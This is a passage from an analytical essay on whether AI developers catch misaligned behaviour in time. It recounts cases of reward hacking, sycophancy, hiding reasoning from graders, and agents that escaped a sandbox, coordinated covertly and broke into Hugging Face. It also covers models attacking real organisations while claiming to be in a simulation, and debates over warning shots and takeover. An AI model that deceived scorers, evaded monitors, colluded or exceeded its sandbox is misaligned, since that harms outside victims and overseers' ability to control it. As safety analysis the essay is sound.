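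It remains hard to specify what people value in unfamiliar situations, and strong optimisation leads to such situations. Developers can limit how strongly their systems optimise. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as the quantiliser, which picks an action at random from, say, the top 1 per cent instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how far to optimise with a given amount of feedback. But limiting optimisation reduces performance, which is what developers sell, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capability also limits the good it can do.

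A system can also learn a goal other than the intended one even when its reward is correct, as the agent in the coin game did, and better specifications do not solve this problem.

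## Do developers see faults in their systems before those faults do harm?

Better specifications cannot rule out a wrong goal, so developers also have to find wrong goals in the systems they have trained. The first two of the five conditions, that a fault shows early and that developers recognise it, depend on their doing so. This foresight requires developers to predict that a type of fault will occur, detect it in a particular model, and judge what it will lead to if nobody corrects it. So far, they have been good at predicting faults, inconsistent at detecting them and poor at judging their consequences.

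### Reward hacking after a decade of warnings

Reward hacking shows that predicting a fault achieves little by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools, broke into another firm's computers. It includes an animation of the boat that went in circles collecting targets, which OpenAI's researchers had described a decade earlier. The company had foreseen this type of fault and invested heavily in catching it, but its agents still cheated.

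The fault is hard to eliminate because any new training task can introduce it. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning in "environments", each of which combines a task, such as repairing software, with a program that scores the result. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model can learn to use it. If the task is impossible to do honestly, only cheating earns a reward, and training strengthens it whenever it occurs.

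Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how hard it is to catch this at scale. Anthropic began building tools to detect such behaviour starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it noticed only late in training. By spring 2026 it was reviewing all its environments automatically, before and during training. But staff were producing environments faster than the system could check them, and a person had to decide on each one it flagged. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process.

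During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. These included broken and misconfigured tasks as well as those that rewarded cheating. Anthropic also found that some flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, even though the company had predicted the faults and its monitors had detected them.

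### What cheating can turn into

Researchers were less prepared for how a narrow fault in training can affect the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. On questions unrelated to code, which they had picked to bring out the effect, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost none. In a comparison run, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

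The researchers chose the questions and deliberately trained the model on bad code, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. A follow-up paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), gives more relevant evidence about foresight. It reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. The survey is weak evidence about any particular developer, but its timing guards against hindsight.

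Later that year, Anthropic found that reward hacking could lead to a similar spread of misbehaviour. Its researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding environments they knew could be cheated. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model went on cheating. Because the researchers had given the model information on how to cheat, the experiment did not show whether ordinary training would have the same result.

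Anthropic's 2026 experiment came closer to ordinary training. The company trained a large model on 80 real environments that a model had cheated in during at least one training run or that reviewers had found hackable. It then placed the trained model in versions of that summer's security incidents in which another language model simulated the computers. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test area and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

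This is good evidence that heavy exposure to hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about how many such environments a normal training run contains, since Anthropic concentrated the faults on purpose and simulated everything the model did. Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that gaps in it contributed to those that occurred, but outsiders cannot easily check either claim. By mid-2026, developers knew that a narrow fault could spread, but not how far it had spread in the models they were about to test.

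### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025 Anthropic also ran an exercise on detection alone, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models favour, including things they favour by mistake. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, investigated the model. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

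So developers have an advantage over outside testers because they have access to the model's internals and data. But the exercise was easier than the real task in some ways. The teams knew there was something to find, and the training data contained documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden goal and has no document describing one.

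### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

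The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so their ratings were an imperfect proxy for what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI could have noticed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update before release. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI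 gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The numbers were a poor check on this fault because training had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, and the trial then measured whether users were pleased. Such a test can show that the model is good at earning the reward, but not whether the reward matches what the developer wants. The testers noticed something the measurements missed because they judged the model by a different standard.

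By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent Monday restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This partly supports the reassuring argument, because OpenAI repaired a visible fault in a weak system within days. But the fault was already affecting users when OpenAI recognised it. The company had foreseen that a model might flatter people, but it admitted that it had not paid enough attention to how many people now came to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

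### Three days of training undone

Anthropic caught a fault earlier in February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had evidently picked up the habit in training environments that did mention one. It was also piling up caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

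Here the developer recognised reward hacking from a small sign, before release and with modest effort. The sign was unusually helpful because it appeared in the model's own output. A model that had learned to please a reviewer without addressing the reviewer in its output would have been harder to spot.

The correction also left other faults in the training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, notes that Anthropic accidentally let the scoring in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. It was at least the second such accident at the company. Developers try to avoid this because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood argues that the accidents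 show inadequate processes, and that such mistakes would be much more dangerous with more powerful systems. Anthropic has confirmed that it accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, and traced the mistake to several misconfigurations in its software.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that nearly all the severe incidents had occurred in earlier internal versions of the model and that the final version was "greatly improved". Anthropic added that reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to have disappeared completely.

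### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious case began in a safety test. OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to learn what safeguards they need, and it turns off many of those safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In July 2026, agents taking one of these tests escaped their isolated environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release.

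OpenAI had several chances to see this coming. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal service during training, and then reached the internet without permission | In late May, one team observed an agent doing both things |
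| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during a security test | Responders followed up an alert and traced it to the test and its improvised message board; the on-call staff advised that they need not stop the run |
| 4 to 5 July | Overloaded the shared service until it failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control, shut the service down and cancelled the agents' credentials |
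| 7 to 8 July | Built a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not yet know of the attack |
| 19 to 20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Staff investigated a security alert and connected the activity with Hugging Face |

The first clear sign came about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. At least some people at OpenAI knew that agents were passing messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. They repaired the compromised service as a security problem, which removed the board but not the agents' tendency to build one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing warning signs and failing to act on them. In terms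 of the five conditions, the fault showed early, but the people with the power to act did not recognise it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account of what the agents did. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent, which had started with an impossible task, was able to direct hundreds of others. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway.

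Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the secret codes that counted as answers. But they had read a published description of the test, and they concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had got each code by the intended method. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

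METR said its investigation had substantial limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important without the text indicating it. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI systems for much of the reading, and those systems often made mistakes. METR also could not confirm the claims in OpenAI's separate report. The two accounts differ somewhat in emphasis. OpenAI called the agents' search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, whereas METR thought the agents focused more on the scorer than on stealing answers.

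Nobody had worked out what several small and fairly familiar faults in OpenAI's agents would do in combination, with hundreds of agents running at once. OpenAI now believes that training some models to cooperate on shared tasks taught agents to cooperate where nobody had allowed it. It also had not realised how far agents would go on tasks that they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The company later found that complicated cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

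OpenAI already had monitors that might have prevented the attack. They read models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of the company's internal coding work, but OpenAI had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this may be generous because it improved them after studying the incident. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround its public products. These findings support the view that competent developers can control such systems. They also show that OpenAI had applied its best protections to released products but not where its most capable experimental model was working.

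One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one. OpenAI also called it a warning shot.

### When a model takes the world for a test

After learning of the incident at OpenAI, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations during security tests built by an outside partner. The scan had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. A fault had therefore done real harm about seven months before the developer knew of it. A further search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists break-ins by Google's and Meta's models, and reports that OpenAI later halted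 the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and that Anthropic delayed training its latest model.

In a later assessment of its four cases, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In each case the company's testing partner had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the two faults it blamed. These were biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It had measured the faults, but it did not know how much damage they could do in a situation it had not thought to create.

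In these cases, Anthropic's models were on the real internet, and in two of them the models' reasoning treated it as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. This is close to the reverse of what researchers have long feared, which is that a model might recognise a test, behave well until it is over, and behave differently afterwards.

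Anthropic first took such statements more or less at face value, but later withdrew that judgement. Its researchers edited the evidence in the transcript to make the setting look more real, then reran the model from points partway through. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when given unambiguous proof. Separate copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model claimed to be in a simulation partly because the claim was convenient, though evidence from its internal activity supported that reading only weakly.

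Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, against about 30 per cent for two successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The successors did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. On the real internet they might have stopped, or they might have called it a simulation too, as Mythos 5 did. A simulated test cannot show which they would do, and a developer cannot responsibly run the test on real companies. As models get better at telling tests from ordinary use, both good and bad behaviour in tests will be harder to interpret.

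### Reading a model's reasoning

If tests become less informative, developers can still watch what models do and read what they write as they work. Monitorability is the extent to which people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. It is often surprisingly good at present. The agents at OpenAI wrote openly that their attack was probably unauthorised, and the company's monitors were very effective at flagging such passages once the company ran them.

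But the same method would have failed on the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. They caught the other cases but missed this one, because they too accepted the model's insistence that nothing was real. Anthropic's separate system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, so developers do not depend on reading reasoning alone. However, Anthropic built that system after the incidents, using what it had learned from them.

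A model's written reasoning can also leave out what developers most need to see. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a training episode in which Mythos Preview considered internally how to keep a grader from noticing its actions, but wrote none of this in its visible notes. Anthropic could tell only because it had tools to examine the model's internal activity. At OpenAI, METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own work and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it assessed. The agents were trying to mislead a scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

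Training can also weaken monitoring. If a developer accidentally trains on a model's chain of thought, as happened with Mythos Preview, the model may only learn to reason less openly, and a monitor would then show an improvement that has not occurred. Anthropic says that it designed its newest training monitor to avoid rewarding evasion. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is more capable than its predecessors and also better at avoiding monitoring. This counts against the expectation that more capable systems will reveal their faults.

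### What a test can predict

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes limits of testing that apply even when a model hides nothing. A test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a failure may mean only that the testers did not get the best out of the model. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5 per cent of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting tools, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts.

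This matters more for a misaligned system than for misuse. Testers judging the risk of misuse need only be better than likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, but testers judging an autonomous system would have to be as good at this as the system itself, which may use abilities that no person has thought to ask for. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that tests give no robust evidence of good intentions. A test that seems to let a model misbehave unobserved can catch a bad one, but a model that passes may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

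Testing also has a statistical limit. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that at least one of *n* test runs reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and a developer needs about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If 500 million people use the model once a week, the fault appears about 50,000 times a week. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real use. None of Anthropic's pre-release tests resembled the situation in which Mythos 5 went wrong, so running more of them would not have helped.

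Predicting the next model is harder still. Developers hope to see a "precursor" first, a weaker version of a dangerous ability that gives them time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that both may arrive together. In 2026, precursors did appear, at least for these faults. The agents at OpenAI passed notes and got around their internet restrictions in May, well before they attacked anyone, and Anthropic had recorded mild recklessness in earlier models. These warnings failed because people did not know what they were precursors of. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that parts of the discussion concerned only failures like those it had already identified in that model, not all future alignment risks.

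Barnett and Thiergart also warned that testing a finished model may come too late for misalignment, because training a powerful system and using it internally could themselves lead to a loss of control. This prediction has held up well. Pinker's advice to test a system thoroughly before giving it control of anything assumes that the testing itself is safe. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the harm occurred during the tests, while the developers were still examining the models and many of the usual safeguards were turned off.

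## Would small failures come before a catastrophic one, and would their lessons carry over?

OpenAI had a small failure about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face and could have acted on it. Many people who expect gradual progress to keep AI safe think this is how things will usually go, and that each small failure will teach developers something that makes later systems safer. Two of the five conditions depend on this expectation, because they require the fault to show early and the fix to hold in stronger systems.

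### The continuity argument

The argument starts from the claim that a training method that would give a very powerful system a wrong goal probably gives weaker systems wrong goals too. A weak system pursues its goal clumsily, so people notice, and they can stop it because it is weak. They then change the training. The next system is only a little more capable, so most of what they learned still applies, and they can see and correct any new fault. By the time a system is strong enough to cause a catastrophe, developers have been through this many times.

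The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that if developers' methods fail to keep AI systems from seeking power, people will probably see this first in comparatively weak systems. Weaker systems are easier to correct, and they are more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them, because it takes strategic skill to foresee getting caught. Carlsmith calls such episodes warning shots, including those that developers provoke on purpose in a contained setting. He thought they should make people very worried, and that it is better to have them early, when they are easier to control and leave more time to respond. He did not count the false statements of GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, as warning shots. The most worrying failures, such as behaving well in tests while planning to seek power later, require a system that understands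 the difference between a test and real use.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human judgements, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a series of weaker systems will come before very powerful AI, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He thought the slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the economy. The essay is about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff would be hectic, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate.

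When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in 2021, the main disagreement that emerged was about what happens before anyone has a superintelligent system. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and security, later listed what happens in this period as one of three questions that Yudkowsky's 2025 book on AI leaves open. Christiano may have become less confident of a slow takeoff. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay revisiting an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments, reports that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff, by his own definition, a 40 per cent chance. This report is second-hand and concerns the pace of change more than whether weaker systems will come first.

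Carlsmith distinguishes a fast takeoff, which takes little calendar time, from a discontinuous one, which goes much faster than past trends would have predicted. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous, so developers in a continuous takeoff would have intermediate systems to learn from, but not necessarily much time with each.

Events since 2021 have supported the first step of the argument. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* says that early writing on AI safety often assumed things would go from seeming fine to being lost quite suddenly, and that this assumption now looks weaker. One reason it gives is that AI abilities have turned out to be jagged, meaning that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another. For example, a system can be skilled enough to break into a company's computers but bad at hiding the break-in.

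### Why warnings could become rarer

Carlsmith did not think that warning shots would be enough to prevent catastrophe in a gradual takeoff. One of his reasons is that they may become rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. A more capable system better understands what people are looking for and which attempts to gain power they would stop.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose a system with a wrong goal would gain as much from an unauthorised attempt to get resources as it would lose by getting caught, so it tries whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is below one half. A weak system estimates that chance at 40 per cent when it is really 95, so it tries and usually gets caught. A stronger system with the same goal correctly estimates 95 per cent and does nothing. The incidents stop, and the developers conclude that their latest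 correction worked. If the stronger system is later given a job where the chance of getting caught is only 10 per cent, it will try, and will probably succeed.

Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour might be very short, or might never occur. A system that understands how money or computing power would be useful to it may soon understand the consequences of getting caught, because the two kinds of understanding are closely related. This could happen even if AI in general were improving slowly.

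Christiano's later essay, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), gives a partial answer. Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which weeds out any system that holds back. A system that can do something terrifying will therefore come after one that did something slightly less impressive in plain view. This is a good argument that a system's abilities will show, but a weaker one that its goals will, because a system can do excellent work in training whatever it would do with more freedom. Christiano also disputes that nobody can study deception in advance. Researchers can build small systems that deceive and test methods for catching them, as Anthropic did when it hid an objective in a model and asked other teams to find it.

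The incidents of 2026 were more serious than earlier ones, and the agents often wrote down that they were breaking rules, so these incidents don't show warnings becoming rarer. But a decline in warnings caused by better judgement would look much like one caused by better goals. Claude Mythos 5's successors caused harm less often in a simulated version of its worst incident, and when they did cause harm, they had first correctly stated that the setting was simulated.

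People also have to agree that they have seen a warning. The pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote in 2024 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", since what alarms one person is a minor and easily patched bug to another. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares recall that around 2010, people would say the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. By 2025, they write, AI systems had done both in laboratory tests, a small fraction of the time and in contrived settings, and people barely reacted. A slightly more determined attempt is then no longer news. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that there may be no unmistakable sign while systems are still too weak to be dangerous. They argue that harm does not grow in proportion to capability,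 so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that people would draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, AI companies might say that the chatbot was too stupid to see the trick and that the solution is to build a smarter one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the COVID-19 pandemic as a precedent. Scientists have not settled whether it began with a laboratory leak, but they think that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. They note that such research continued largely unrestricted in 2025. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

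Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people would shrug off warning signs has held up poorly. Companies, governments and the press did not treat the attack on Hugging Face as old news. But that attack hit a real company, and the earlier signs that OpenAI's staff saw internally in May and June did get something like a shrug.

### The first attempt that has to work

Yudkowsky's best-known argument applies however many warnings there are. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, describes having to solve many problems "on the first critical try". AI systems can be divided into those that people could still stop if they turned out to have a wrong goal and those that people could not. People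 can learn only from failures in the first group, but the fix has to work in the second. However small the steps between systems, some system will be the first that people could not stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case does not depend on fast progress. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* they write that they have no confident view on whether AI will stall at various points on the way to superintelligence, and the AI in their book's central story is deliberately not far beyond human ability. They argue that a weak system that researchers can study safely differs in many critical ways, including the options it has, from the first one that could overpower humanity. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which restates the argument before attacking it, explains that nobody can train a system not to replace people with puppets that praise it, because the system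 could never do that during training. On this argument, behaving well 95 per cent of the time would not be enough either, since behaviour that is mostly good in ordinary conditions may not produce a mostly good outcome once the system has power.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars. He writes in his review of the book that engineers have only approximated the conditions until the craft enters the Martian atmosphere. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

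Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often slides from this to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything from failures before then. He argues that researchers can experiment on small versions of the problem, and that they already have standards for understanding models' inner workings that they cannot yet meet. He also doubts that systems will change drastically around the first critical try, because developers keep training them as their abilities grow, rather than training a weak system once and then releasing it as a strong one.

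Whether an AI system could overpower humanity depends on its opponents as well as its own abilities. Carlsmith expects a future world to be much better than that of 2021 at detecting and containing AI misbehaviour, partly with the help of other AI systems. Christiano thinks that by the time one system could defeat humanity with exotic technology, other AI systems would already have either killed people by more mundane means or radically advanced research. Either possibility makes it less plausible that a single system would suddenly overpower an unprepared world, though only the second is reassuring. Defending systems would also help less if they had the same fault as the system they were meant to contain. Carlsmith points out that people could lose control to many competing systems even if none of them ruled alone.

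The first-attempt argument is sound, but it does little to show how likely the attempt is to fail. Every aeroplane makes a first flight, and engineers' predictions about it are usually right, because nothing their calculations depended on changes when the plane leaves the ground. The risk with AI depends on whether something the fix relied on changes when the system gains the power to win. Little may change if the system behaves well because training gave it roughly the right goal, but if it behaves well because people would otherwise catch it, gaining that power removes the only thing restraining it. The argument is therefore strongest where Carlsmith's worry about strategic systems is also justified, and on its own it gives no reason for the near-certainty of disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares express.

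### Can each generation help align the next?

Optimists such as Christiano also expect AI systems to be useful for alignment research before they are catastrophically dangerous. He argues that by the time AI systems could double the pace of AI research overall, they should also greatly speed up work on alignment.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* makes this concrete. Suppose developers have an AI that reliably follows instructions on machine learning research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and suppose that building a trustworthy system for 24-month tasks is itself a 12-month task. The developers ask the first system to build the second, which then builds a third, and so on, so that no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The essay suggests ways for a system to supervise a better one, such as running many copies of itself to grade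 a single piece of work, or setting forecasting problems from historical data, where it has the answers and the better system does not.

The essay calls the result a "basin", in which a partly aligned system produces a better aligned one. Ten thousand copies of an AI that matches a good researcher, running at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year, but research in which each step depends on the previous one would advance only ten years in that time.

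Errors could also accumulate. Going from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks takes ten doublings. If each handover had a 99 per cent chance of preserving the system's good behaviour, and nobody could repair a failure afterwards, the whole chain would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, falling to about 60 per cent if the chance at each handover were 95 per cent. The basin is supposed to prevent this by letting later systems correct earlier ones' mistakes, and the optimistic case depends heavily on that correction working.

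Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such a system before alignment is solved. They say a merely human-level AI would not solve it. The essay's author thinks trustworthy AIs that can do year-long research projects would be enough, perhaps in large numbers, and asks why a system trained to follow instructions on such projects would stop following them on similar ones.

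Readers of the essay replied that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Another program can check whether a model has altered the tests for its code, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a proposed change to an AI would make it more obedient or only better at avoiding oversight. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* adds that this plan tries to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with untried methods, and that handing more of the work to AI makes it harder to tell whether the plan is working.

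The two sides disagree about how capable an AI must be before it can help with alignment, and about whether people or weaker systems can check its work. Christiano thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research. That is true of a proof or a working engine, but less clearly true of the claim an alignment researcher eventually has to make, that a system will behave well in a situation nobody can safely create. The optimists' best reply is that the first step only requires a claim that next year's system will behave well on work like this year's.

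*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies the same reasoning to existing models. Developers needed methods that would carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to GPT-5.5, not methods that would carry over directly from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. On this view, developers have already carried their methods over successfully through a series of language models.

### Do corrections remove the fault or its visible signs?

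Commenters on that essay disputed how successful the handovers have been. One said that OpenAI's o3 had a reputation for lying, that a later Claude model struck some users as sycophantic, and that its successor was less sycophantic but colder and more argumentative. This commenter did not see these faults as major signs of danger, but doubted that developers had each change under control. Another argued that with each release there is less reason to be confident in models' alignment, because the checks depend on models being unable to hide a coherent wrong goal. A third noted that current models delete failing tests less often than earlier ones did. These are impressions, not measurements, and they could all be right if developers reduce the faults they target while new ones appear elsewhere.

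In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic reported that, on tasks designed to measure reward hacking, both models were about two-thirds less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to cheat by writing code that works only for the particular tests. Anthropic had recognised the fault in one model and the next generation showed much less of it, as the continuity argument predicts. A year later, the company was freezing its training environments because too many of them rewarded cheating, and its newest models had broken into real organisations. The earlier correction had worked on the behaviour that the tests measured but did not carry over to long tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, though it may well have prevented something worse.

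*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined whether training against deception carries over to new situations. The researchers taught two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against deceiving people before acting. They then measured how often the models secretly withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task, in situations unlike those used for training. The rate fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Since the tests were new to the models, the training had done more than suppress particular answers. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and making them more aware of this reduced deception, while making them less aware increased it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the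 improvement came from models recognising tests, so although deception had clearly become rarer, nobody could say exactly how much rarer it was outside the laboratory.

More generally, training against visible misbehaviour can teach a system to conceal it, as both Carlsmith and MIRI warn.

Some corrections are more exposed to this problem than others. When Anthropic discarded the part of training in which Claude Mythos Preview had begun addressing an imaginary reviewer, it removed both the habit and its cause. Repairing the environments before the next run also acts on the cause. When OpenAI shut down its agents' message board, the tendency that had produced the board remained. Further training of a finished model falls somewhere in between, and it is the most common correction because it is quick.

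Yudkowsky and Soares describe all of AI developers' repairs as retraining until the bad behaviour appears only in unusual cases. Their example is sycophancy, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. Their description fits that case better than it fits the more recent work on environments. Their underlying complaint is still fair, because even a developer who knows which part of the training encouraged a fault usually cannot identify the fault inside the model, and so cannot check directly that it has gone.

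### Aeroplanes and the space shuttle

Decker used aviation to argue that patching particular faults is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also use aviation, but to show what AI developers lack. They credit exhaustive investigation of every crash for a fatal accident rate that they put below one per twenty million flight hours.

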